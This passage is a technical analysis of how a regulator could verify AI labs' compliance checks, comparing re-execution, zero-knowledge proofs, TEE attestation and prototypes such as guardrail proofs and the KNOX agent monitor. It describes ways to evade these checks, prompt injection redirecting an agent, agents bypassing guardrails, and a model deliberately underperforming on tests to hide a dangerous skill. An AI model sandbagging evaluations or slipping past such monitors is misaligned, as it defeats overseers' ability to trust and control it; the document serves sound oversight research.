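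Eigen Labs tested EigenAI on two servers with H100 GPUs, using 1,000 prompts. Across 10,000 runs, every hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched. Varying the batch size by up to 20% or running other jobs on the GPUs made no difference. Outputs from an A100 and an H100 never matched, although the logits differed by only about $10^{-7}$. The deterministic kernels made requests take about 1.8% longer. That is far less overhead than in vLLM's and SGLang's batch-invariant modes, but EigenAI uses llama.cpp, whose kernels for compressed weights already add numbers in a fixed order.

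A mismatch can result from a hardware fault rather than fraud. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some differences to faulty memory, and operators now have to switch on error correction. The lab and the regulator should therefore repeat a mismatched run at least once before either accuses the other.

The paper claims that a single honest verifier suffices to detect fraud. Detection is not the same as correction, though, because overturning a result takes a committee vote, and the security argument assumes that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' deposits. The penalty is also financial. If cheating would earn the operator $G$, a challenge happens with probability $\pi$ and the operator would then lose a deposit $S$, cheating does not pay when

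$$(1-\pi)\,G < \pi S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi > \frac{G}{G+S}$$

If cheating would gain $1 million and risk a $9 million deposit, it breaks even at a 10% chance of a challenge. This may deter the owner of a trading bot, but a lab hiding a serious violation could have more at stake than any deposit it would agree to pay, so the regulator should aim for a high chance of detection.

The parties don't always have to repeat a whole request to settle a dispute. In the method described in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), both sides compare their intermediate results to find the first layer of the model at which they differ, then the first matrix multiplication at which they differ within that layer. A trusted verifier repeats only that operation. In a model with 64 layers, halving the range each time finds the layer in six comparisons. The intermediate numbers might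 still reveal something about the log entry, so this step also belongs inside the box. Chan and colleagues work for the company DGrid AI, and their performance figures come from simulations. They say the usual challenge window in such systems is seven days, which is too long for trading but not for a regulator's inspection.

### How many entries to recheck

The regulator could save time by rerunning a random sample of the log. If the lab has recorded false verdicts for 1% of its 1,000,000 entries, each randomly chosen entry has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 checks find at least one false verdict is

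$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If only ten verdicts are false, 300 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the regulator has to rerun about 26% of the log, which is the share $f$ for which $(1-f)^{10} = 0.05$.

| False verdicts in 1,000,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% confidence | Time at 20 checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
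| 10,000 | 95% | 300 | 15 seconds |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 0.3% | 259,000 | 3.6 hours |
| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 | 13.2 hours |

Re-running the judge model on a small sample is a good way to catch a lab that has swapped in a more lenient model, because the swap would change many answers. But it will probably miss a lab that runs the agreed model and then falsifies, say, ten incriminating answers. The regulator should worry most about this selective falsification, since a single violation is enough to fail the whole log.

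Rerunning the entire log takes only about 14 hours on one machine, so an occasional inspection has little reason to sample. If the checker runs continuously and time is short, an ordinary program can first pick out the entries that matter. For example, if 20,000 of the million actions were connections to outside computers, the regulator could rerun the judge model on all of them in 17 minutes.

When the regulator does sample, the lab must commit to every verdict before anyone picks the entries. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on strangers' computers using this principle. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid work and risked penalties for invalid work, without knowing which outputs the organisers would check. The regulator should not choose the entries alone either, because it could use the checks to investigate whatever it was curious about. Each side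 can commit to a random number and then reveal it, and the two numbers together can determine the sample.

### Allowing for small differences

If the regulator's GPU is a different type from the lab's, exact comparison fails even when both sides are honest. Some methods therefore accept small differences.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. For every 32 new tokens, the operator saves a 258-byte record of the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. The verifier runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the record. Each activation is a floating-point number, with an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits. The verifier rejects the record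 if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas are too far apart.

In the tests, at most 28 exponents differed between honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels. Altering the prompt made at least 67 differ, and using another model made at least 125 differ. The method therefore produced no false alarms and no misses. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing these same error figures, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than one on new data. They also expect small prompt changes, or slight additional training of the model, to be much harder to detect.

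The check is fast because the text already exists, as in the second run in LLM-42. *INTELLECT-2* reports that checking runs at up to 100 times the speed of generation. The check would save little time on the judge model's one-word answers, because reading the entry already takes nearly all the time.

A more basic weakness, noted in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), is that matching activations show only that the agreed model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. The lab could write "compliant" below an incriminating entry, run both through the agreed model and submit a genuine record of the activations.

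Their own method checks the choice of each token. The verifier recomputes the logits $\ell_i$ and, using the same random seed as the operator, adds the same random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$. The token with the highest total is the one the operator should have produced. If the operator reported token $t$ instead, its score is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

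At temperature 0 the noise disappears, and $\delta$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of the reported token. Honest operators and verifiers agreed on over 98% of tokens. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated the method at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 300 tokens, it almost perfectly identified a model compressed to 4 bits. A variant that also compares activations needed only two tokens. Subtler changes took up to about 5,000 tokens to detect. When the team accepted both A100s and H200s as honest hardware, the normal variation between them hid the smallest changes to one of the Qwen models. The standard score then failed to detect a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most likely options. A score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps did detect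 it.

To the checker, that bug looks a lot like deliberate cheating on 1% of the verdicts. An average is also a poor measure for the regulator, because a few false verdicts barely change it. With a 1% false-alarm rate and one inspection a week, an honest lab would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Any tolerance also lets the lab choose some of the verdicts. If the regulator accepts every answer whose logit is within 0.1 of the top one, the lab can choose whenever the logits for "violation" and "compliant" are closer than that. In tests by Cooper and colleagues on different GPUs, gaps this small occurred for roughly 0.6 to 1.7% of tokens. If the judge model's answers behave similarly, the lab could choose the outcome of 6,000 to 17,000 of its million verdicts. The agreement could send these close cases to the dispute procedure, but people would then have to review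 thousands of entries.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures the same freedom as an amount of information. The better a permitted computation predicts a data centre's output, the less information an operator can hide in that output. If the operator can choose between two words at 2% of tokens, a million tokens can carry 20,000 hidden bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. Exact replay leaves no such choice, which is a good reason to use the same type of GPU for the original run and the replay if possible.

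### The cost of freezing the software

Critics object that exact replay works only if every component of the software stack behaves identically, from the maths libraries and the compiler to the communication between GPUs. Some of these components are closed-source, so the parties cannot repair them, and any update may change the output without warning. Someone therefore has to freeze the stack or retest it after every update, and speed measurements don't include this work.

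EigenAI requires its operators to follow a checklist much like the one for the judge model, but the platform still depends on some closed-source NVIDIA libraries, which Alves and colleagues want to replace.

This objection is stronger for a lab's whole fleet than for the checker. A lab that had to make all its work repeatable would need to revalidate every training run and custom kernel. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that deterministic training adds 1.6 to 8.2% overhead for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. But when several GPUs share the work within each layer, the deterministic settings for combining their results can reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The checker runs one model on one machine, and there is no commercial reason to change either.

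Security updates are harder to avoid, because the regulator should accept attestations only from firmware with fixes for known flaws. Each fix could change the model's output, so the parties would have to repeat their tests each time. They would also have to keep the old version, because a verdict from last year may be reproducible only on last year's software. That version should run on a machine without a network connection, since its flaws will be public by then.

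### What a zero-knowledge proof of inference establishes

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody outside the lab has to run the model on the log. The lab could prove a statement such as "the agreed model, given the agreed prompt and each entry of the log we committed to, answers 'compliant' every time". The regulator learns that this is true and nothing else about the entries. The lab can generate the proof on its own machines, and the regulator doesn't need to inspect them or trust their manufacturer.

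The proof covers only the computation between the committed inputs and the output, so false or missing log entries remain a problem.

Many existing systems hide a company's weights from a customer who already knows the input. The checker instead needs to keep the input secret while the model is public. This is possible, and *NanoZK* (2026) treats both the weights and the input as secret, although its measurements cover only small layers.

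### Turning a model into a provable computation

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so they never round unless the computation includes a rounding step. The weights must therefore become whole numbers with a shared scale, as in the INT8 format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues stress that the proof then applies to this whole-number version, not the floating-point calculation a GPU normally performs, but they consider this acceptable for inference. The lab and the regulator can avoid confusion by making the whole-number version the official judge model and testing its accuracy before adopting it.

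Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to repeat. Suppose the lab claims that $AB = C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last number should be 50. The regulator picks a random vector $r$, say $(1, 2)$, and calculates $A(Br) = (63, 143)$ and $Cr = (63, 145)$. The results differ, so the claim is false. With numbers modulo a prime $p$, a false claim passes this check with probability at most $1/p$. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. Proof systems for language models often use a related method called sumcheck, which does not require the regulator to read the matrices. Combined with commitments, sumcheck can keep the numbers secret.

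Other steps do not consist of additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials and a division to turn scores into probabilities. The lab can prove that each input and its result appear together in a table that both sides know. It can also supply the result and prove that it is consistent with the input. To show that 100 divided by 7 is 14, rounded down, the lab supplies the remainder 2, and the proof confirms that $7 \times 14 + 2 = 100$ and that 2 is less than 7. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system that handles softmax and similar steps by checking a supplied result. These steps are still slow to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax accounts for 56 to 64% of the proving time for models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters.

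The lab must not choose the random numbers itself, or it could pick ones that hide an error. A standard technique derives them from a hash of everything the lab has committed to so far. Anyone can then check the finished proof without exchanging messages with the lab.

A large model is too big for a single proof, so developers split the work into smaller proofs. *NanoZK* creates one proof for each layer and publishes a hash of the values passed between layers, so different machines can work on different layers at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) merges smaller proofs into one whose size does not depend on the model. The paper adapts the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 to this method.

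### How long a proof takes

The usual reference point is zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Both Ong and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues treat this as the cost of a single token and conclude that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take weeks. That appears to be a misreading. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), zkLLM's time of roughly 15 minutes covers an input of 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's speed as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, which agrees:

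$$\frac{803 \text{ seconds}}{13 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}048} \approx 30.2 \times 10^{-12} \text{ seconds}$$

*Sable*'s own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for the model Qwen2.5-32B. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a faster GPU. The system reproduces every rounding step exactly, but its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so the lab could not use them to hide its log. *Sable* also cites FlashProve, which offers zero knowledge and takes 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter the model uses for a token.

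These speeds allow an estimate for the lab's log. If the prompt, the rule and one entry come to 500 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter judge model at *Sable*'s speed needs

$$0.48 \times 10^{-12} \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 500 \approx 7.7 \text{ seconds}$$

per entry, or 12 seconds at the slower speed. A proof for all 1,000,000 entries would take one GPU between 89 and 139 days, while 100 GPUs would need about a day. At zkLLM's speed, the same log would have kept one GPU busy for 15 years. Running the judge model without a proof takes about 14 hours, so the proof still multiplies the work by 150 to 240.

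Without a powerful GPU, provers can handle only much smaller models. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that proving a model with 250,000 parameters took 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds for an older tool. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the open-source system DeepProve at 57 tokens per minute on an ordinary processor, for a model with 270 million parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes systems like DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary inference.

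Checking a proof is usually quick, but not always quicker than repeating the computation. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports a proof for part of a single transformer block, one of the repeated units that make up a language model. The proof took 40.9 seconds to generate and 0.18 seconds to verify. Running that part again took 0.09 seconds, so a regulator who is allowed to see the data would gain nothing from such a proof.

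*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise that needs less computation. The operator commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It then reveals the activations and weights along a path through the network for the verifier to check. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's inference. The Merkle-tree method checks only part of the computation, and it discloses activations, so the lab would have to trust that these reveal nothing important about its log.

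### The three methods compared

| | Attestation | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator has to trust | The chip's maker, and that nobody has broken the chip | At least one honest rerun on the same type of GPU | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Extra cost | About 1 to 3% if well configured, up to 40% if not | One more run for each entry checked, plus the overhead of determinism | Roughly 150 to 240 times the original work in the example |
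| Who can see the log | Nobody, if the TEE holds | Whoever controls the second machine, unless it is a TEE or under joint guard | Nobody outside the lab |
| Maturity | Standard feature of server processors and recent data-centre GPUs | Working software, including a commercial platform | Research systems for models of about 32 billion parameters and more |

Chan and colleagues combine a trusted execution environment (TEE), re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs. The TEE gives an immediate answer, anyone can challenge it by rerunning the computation, and the operator must supply a zero-knowledge proof for a random selection of fewer than 1% of requests. The lab and the regulator could adopt a similar arrangement, with a full rerun in the locked room as the main check. Proofs would then be most useful for entries that the lab considers too sensitive to leave its own machines. Proving 300 such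 entries would take between 38 minutes and an hour on one GPU. The regulator should insist on a proof for every one, because the lab would put the ten verdicts it wanted to falsify in that group.

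## Prototypes that check an AI system's behaviour

A rerun or a proof can confirm that the judge model gave a particular verdict, but neither shows how well a sealed check works on an actual AI system. Several research teams have built prototypes to find out. One prototype tests a model before release, another filters every reply, and a third approves or blocks every action an agent proposes. All the results come from the teams that built the prototypes.

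### A signed benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. The developer wants to keep its model secret and the auditor its questions, so Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed putting both into a TEE:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, a TEE compresses it and signs a statement that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
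2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and scoring program. The TEE runs the test, releases one overall score, and publishes it in a tamper-evident log with an attestation.
3. **Use.** When a customer later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The customer receives the answer with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

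The last step stops a developer from testing one model and selling another. The audit step needs a small correction. Schnabl and colleagues state that its attestation binds the score to the model and the test, but in their pseudocode the signed data contain only the hashes of the model and the test, not the score. If implemented as written, the pseudocode would let a developer publish a better score next to a genuine attestation.

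The team built the prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for cloud customers, which had no access to a GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries, and conversations that might provoke toxic replies. For comparison, the team ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a GPU:

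| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues found that running the model in an enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on ordinary processors ($5.80 against $2.61 in the first two columns). The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, and the rest of the increase came from needing a larger machine at twice the hourly price. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

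The team expected a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Asad and Grunseid have since measured performance losses of 1 to 3% for well-configured inference on such GPUs, so overhead is no longer a strong objection to this design.

Signed scores can still vary between runs. The compressed model got between 48.6% and 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions right in three runs, and the team attributes the small differences to random sampling of tokens. With a pass mark of 50%, the same model would have passed twice and failed once. An agreement that relies on a benchmark therefore needs deterministic inference, or at least a margin around the pass mark. The protocol also lets a developer serve the full model based on the compressed model's score, although the two may behave differently.

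Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a false score but increases the risk of a leak, because a break in any one of the TEEs would expose the model and the questions.

Even a correct score measures only how the model answered those prompts. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, for instance to hide a dangerous skill, and the attestation would still be valid. The regulator also learns nothing about what the lab's agents do after the test.

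### A filter on every reply

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an AI system while people are using it. A guardrail is a filter that examines the system's messages and blocks those that break a rule. Customers see only the replies, so a developer could advertise a guardrail and then leave it out without their knowing.

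In the prototype, the TEE measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and its messages must pass through that program. For each reply, the TEE can sign a statement containing the program's measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. This lets the customer confirm that the guardrail ran without seeing the agent's instructions.

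The team tested this on Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer than outside the enclave. The paper gives an average of 34%, although the four increases it lists average 30%. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. At $0.192 per hour, the machine cost 18.5 times as much as one that could run the agent without an enclave, but still only about $140 a month.

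Jin and colleagues also simulated three kinds of cheating by changing the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials test whether the team assembled the parts correctly, but not whether an attacker could break into the enclave.

The prototype has no judge model inside the TEE, which the lab's checker would need. One of its guardrails uses Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, but the program calls this model through an outside company's service. The attestation can therefore show that the program sent the message to that service, but not which model answered.

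The team's demonstration on the messaging service Telegram has another gap, because its signed data include the reply but not the question. A customer who receives "No, that is too risky" with a valid attestation could not later prove what question the agent was answering.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and practise getting harmful replies past it. The TEE also does not measure the agent, which might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. The team therefore recommends letting developers load only text prompts, not code.

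### EU sandboxes and the case for KNOX

Filtering replies is not enough for agents, which can do harm without writing anything objectionable. *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out that an attested enclave can still take an unauthorised sequence of actions. A checker therefore has to examine the actions themselves, as the prototype in *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) does.

KNOX is designed for the regulatory sandboxes in the European Union's AI Act. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, according to an agreed plan. Marcelin explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, that each EU member state must set up or join at least one sandbox, but companies take part voluntarily. The KNOX paper, however, states that regulations require companies to run their models in a sandbox before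 release.

Marcelin cites an August 2025 survey that found only Spain's sandbox in operation. The Spanish sandbox later hosted 12 high-risk AI systems. Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up sandboxes. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI* moves the deadline to 2 August 2027, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* confirms that the amendment now applies.

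The law describes an administrative procedure but does not specify the technology. The authority must write an exit report on what happened in the sandbox, and must supply written proof of the activities if the company asks. The company can use both documents to help show that it complies with the Act. Duddu and colleagues conclude that a sandbox needs evidence that nobody can alter and that authorities in several countries can each verify without exposing the company's model.

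### A plan that the agent has to follow

KNOX divides an agent's work between two language models. The planner reads only the user's prompt and lists, in order, the tool calls the task requires. A tool call is a request to use another program, such as an email service. The executor then makes the calls and reads web pages, files and messages from outside. These may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an AI system follow someone else's instructions.

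The plan goes into a policy manifest, which a TEE signs before the executor starts. A monitor inside the TEE then compares every proposed action with the manifest:

| Rule in the manifest | What the monitor checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The tool, its parameters and its place in the sequence | Comparison of hashes |
| System calls | Requests to the operating system, such as opening a file | Comparison with a list |
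| Stop conditions | Time limits, resource limits and stop signals | Exact test |
| Law | Whether a disclosure complies with the chosen regulation | Judge model |

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and email the summary to an auditor. The planner lists two calls, $e_1$ for the summary and $e_2$ for the email. The monitor allows the executor's action $\alpha$ at step $j$ only if

$$H(\alpha) = H(e_j)$$

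If a sentence hidden in the report causes the executor to email a competitor instead, the recipient differs from the one in $e_2$, so the hashes don't match. The monitor blocks the email and records the attempt. It would also block an email with the correct contents and recipient if the executor sent it at the wrong time.

This check shows that the agent did what the user asked, but it doesn't test whether the user was allowed to ask for it. If a lab employee tells an agent to make an unapproved connection to an outside computer, the planner will list the connection and the monitor will find a match. The paper's sample manifest also fixes the recipient of an email but not its text, which the planner can't predict. The email to the auditor could therefore contain data the auditor has no right to see.

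The legal check is meant to catch such cases. KNOX reduces each disclosure to five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the data are about, the type of data, and the terms of the transfer. In an example from Duddu and colleagues, a hospital's agent sends a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, the legal answer would change even though the other four elements stayed the same.

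The judge model reads the five elements and the regulation, then answers "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". The monitor blocks only "non-compliant" actions. It lets "not applicable" actions through and leaves them for a person to check later. A lab could try to evade the judge model by getting actions labelled "not applicable", so the regulator should count and review these cases.

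A tool that is already running can also make system calls that never pass through the monitor. KNOX limits these with three Linux features, which restrict the calls a program can make, the files it can reach and the amount of resources it can use. The limits depend on the plan, so an agent that doesn't need a terminal or the network for its task can't start other programs or open connections.

In 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the unauthorised system calls, and the operating-system limits stopped the rest. But the attestation doesn't directly show that KNOX installed these limits, because KNOX computes them for each prompt after the launch measurement. The signed manifest shows which limits KNOX should have applied. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the installed limits to one of TDX's runtime registers, but have not yet done so. They therefore overstate what the current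 prototype can do when they later say that verifiers can confirm offline that the operating system enforced the network limits.

### One attestation for the whole run

KNOX records each action, check and result as a node in an execution graph. The nodes form a hash chain like the one used for logs. If several agents work in parallel, each has its own branch. A separate value, $s$, fixes the shape of the graph, so nobody can remove a whole branch unnoticed. The processor signs the last chain value and $s$ once, at the end. This attestation covers every node and takes about 4 milliseconds. KNOX signs individual records with a key it creates inside the TEE, and each of these signatures takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

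A regulator can check the finished graph without contacting the lab. The regulator verifies the attestation, recomputes the chain, compares the models' hashes with the agreed ones, and repeats every exact comparison between the plan and the actions. It also confirms that each agent the planner started has a branch.

KNOX's weak point is that it loses the whole run, including the evidence collected so far, if the machine crashes or the operator kills the program. A lab that sees its agent commit a violation could therefore cut the power and start again. The regulator can guard against this by requiring the lab to send the hash of each manifest to a witness before the run begins, and by treating any manifest without a finished graph as a failed check.

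KNOX also protects different secrets from those in the lab's example. It hides the model's weights, but the graph contains the tool calls, so a regulator who reads it sees what the agents did and for whom. To keep the actions private, the lab could give the graph to a sealed rule-checker that verifies it and releases only the verdict.

Some violations may be visible only when someone compares the actions of several agents. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for computing clusters that attests whether an agent's actions fit the job it was authorised to do. AEGIS also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. This could help detect a leak in which one agent collects customers' names and another sends them out, but each action looks harmless in its own record.

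### How KNOX performed

Duddu and colleagues ran KNOX on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The planner and the judge model were separate copies of Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers tried three models as the executor: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B. The test cases came from InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark with 333 simulated tools in 40 groups, such as Gmail and Slack. The tools returned placeholder answers, so no agent accessed a real account.

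The team created 400 flows, or test cases, 10 for each group of tools. They used 150 to test the legal rules, 75 compliant and 75 non-compliant. The rules came from the GDPR, which protects personal data in the EU, and HIPAA, which protects health records in the United States. The team also arranged the flows into 13 combinations of tasks and agents, with up to six of each. These combinations tested different kinds of execution graph but added no new legal questions.

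The exact checks made no errors. They blocked every forbidden action they could see and allowed every permitted one, for all executors. This is what one would expect from comparing hashes, and it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The judge model did less well:

| Executor | Violations blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
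| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The same judge model produced all three rows. The team scored a flow only if the executor disclosed the protected data, so each row may rest on a different set of cases. The paper does not give the number of cases behind each percentage, which makes the differences hard to interpret. For example, 81.8% could be 9 out of 11 or 54 out of 66. The 95% confidence interval would be about 52 to 95% for the smaller sample and 71 to 89% for the larger one.

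Even if the judge model blocked all 75 violations, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need to test about 300 different violations without a miss.

The test cases were also fairly clear. A compliant flow differed from its non-compliant partner only in whether the recipient was permitted and the person had given consent. The lab's judge model would have the harder task of deciding whether "fine, same set-up as Tuesday" counts as approval. The tests did not include a dishonest lab either. The paper's attacker can plant text in outside sources but does not write approval notes to suit the judge model.

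KNOX added less than 1% to the running time in every test, and at most 0.42% with all four kinds of check active. These figures cover only the comparisons, hashing and signatures. They exclude the slowdown from running the models in a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% based on earlier measurements. The judge model's running time appears to be part of the baseline, which was 29 to 231 seconds for the legal checks and 6 to 117 seconds for the plan checks. Asking a language model about each disclosure is therefore probably slow, even though the record-keeping adds little time.

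### A thousand violations in a million actions

Suppose the lab's log contains 1,000 violations among its 1,000,000 actions, and the judge model performs as it did with Gemma. It would catch 818 violations and miss 182. It would also flag 7.5% of the 999,000 innocent actions, or about 74,900. The share of flags that point to a real violation would be

$$\frac{818}{818 + 74{,}925} \approx 1.1\%$$

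This is an illustration, as nobody has tested KNOX on a log like this, and its error rates could be better or worse. The percentage is low mostly because violations are rare. They made up half of the legal test cases but only one in a thousand actions here, so even a small error rate on innocent actions produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the results for Llama held here, the judge model would catch all 1,000 violations but raise about 40,000 false alarms.

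At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 6,300 hours, or more than three working years, to review them all. A simple yes-or-no verdict would be useless, because at this error rate even a log of ten innocent actions has a 54% chance of producing a flag.

A threshold on the number of flags would not work either. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve an agent if the monitor blocks less than a certain share of its actions. In the example, the judge model would flag 7.50% of actions at a lab with no violations and 7.57% at a lab with 1,000 violations. To tell the two labs apart, the regulator would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but a test on 75 compliant cases leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points. The share of blocked actions is more useful for the exact checks, where a block always means the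 agent departed from its plan.

### Giving the judge model less to decide

Duddu and colleagues propose replacing the judge model with formally verified checks or using several judge models. They advise verifiers to test the judge model on a representative set of disclosures. Their judge model can give different answers to the same question, so they average its results over several runs. Deterministic inference would make this averaging unnecessary.

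An exact check can also go first. As with the reruns, suppose an ordinary program passes on only the log's 20,000 connections to outside computers. The next table assumes that all 1,000 violations are among those connections. For three judge models, it also assumes that they make independent errors and that at least two must agree before the checker flags an action:

| Arrangement | Violations caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
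|---|---|---|---|
| One judge model, all actions | 818 | 74,925 | 1.1% |
| Three judge models, all actions | 913 | 16,015 | 5.4% |
| One judge model, connections only | 818 | 1,425 | 36% |
| Three judge models, connections only | 913 | 305 | 75% |

Narrowing the question helps more than adding judge models. The figures for three judge models are also optimistic, because language models trained on similar text are likely to misread the same approval notes. Even the best arrangement misses 87 violations and produces 305 false accusations against the lab, so the agreement would still need an appeals process.

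The lab and the regulator could go further and rewrite the rule so that it needs no interpretation. An employee would approve a connection by signing a form that names the agent, the destination and an expiry date. A program could then verify the signature and check the three fields against the connection, and "fine, same set-up as Tuesday" would not count as an approval. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a general version, in which a fixed policy uses signed facts to determine whether an action is allowed. Anyone with the recorded inputs can repeat the decision later. An approved action also produces a signed receipt, which the policy for the next action can require.

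An exact rule leaves the judgement to the person who signs the form. An employee may approve a connection without reading the form, and the checker will accept the approval. Some legal rules also depend on facts that no form can establish. The hospital can record "payment" as its reason for sending the laboratory results, but a program can't verify that this is the real reason. For rules like this, it is better to use the judge model to choose cases for people to examine than to have it decide them alone.

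## Prototypes in which a sealed model reads private records

KNOX checks tool calls, which have a regular form, but many of the facts a regulator wants are in messages, notes and documents. Several projects therefore have a sealed model read private text and answer questions about it. They range from an argument with no implementation to a system with detailed measurements of what it leaks.

### A model in place of a go-between

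Two people who distrust each other can give their secrets to an intermediary whom both trust. Multi-party computation (MPC) replaces the intermediary with cryptography. The parties exchange encrypted messages and compute a joint answer without revealing their inputs. Shumailov and colleagues describe two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each company writes a row of digits, with a 1 for each age group it sells to and a 0 for each it doesn't. If the rows are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 1, the number of shared age groups. A small circuit of logic gates can do this calculation. One company encrypts the circuit, and the other runs it without seeing the values inside.

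MPC gets slower as the number of gates in the circuit grows. Nobody can write a small circuit that decides whether two research groups are working on the same problem, because the answer depends on what their project descriptions mean. A language model can judge this, but running one under MPC takes so many gates that Duddu and He report hundreds of seconds per token.

Shumailov and colleagues therefore argue that the model itself can be the intermediary, under three conditions:

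- **No memory between uses.** The model keeps nothing from one set of private data that could affect or leak into a later answer.
- **Controlled information flow.** The parties fix in advance what may enter and leave, and can verify that the system follows these limits.
- **A trustworthy and capable model.** It can do the task well enough for everyone involved.

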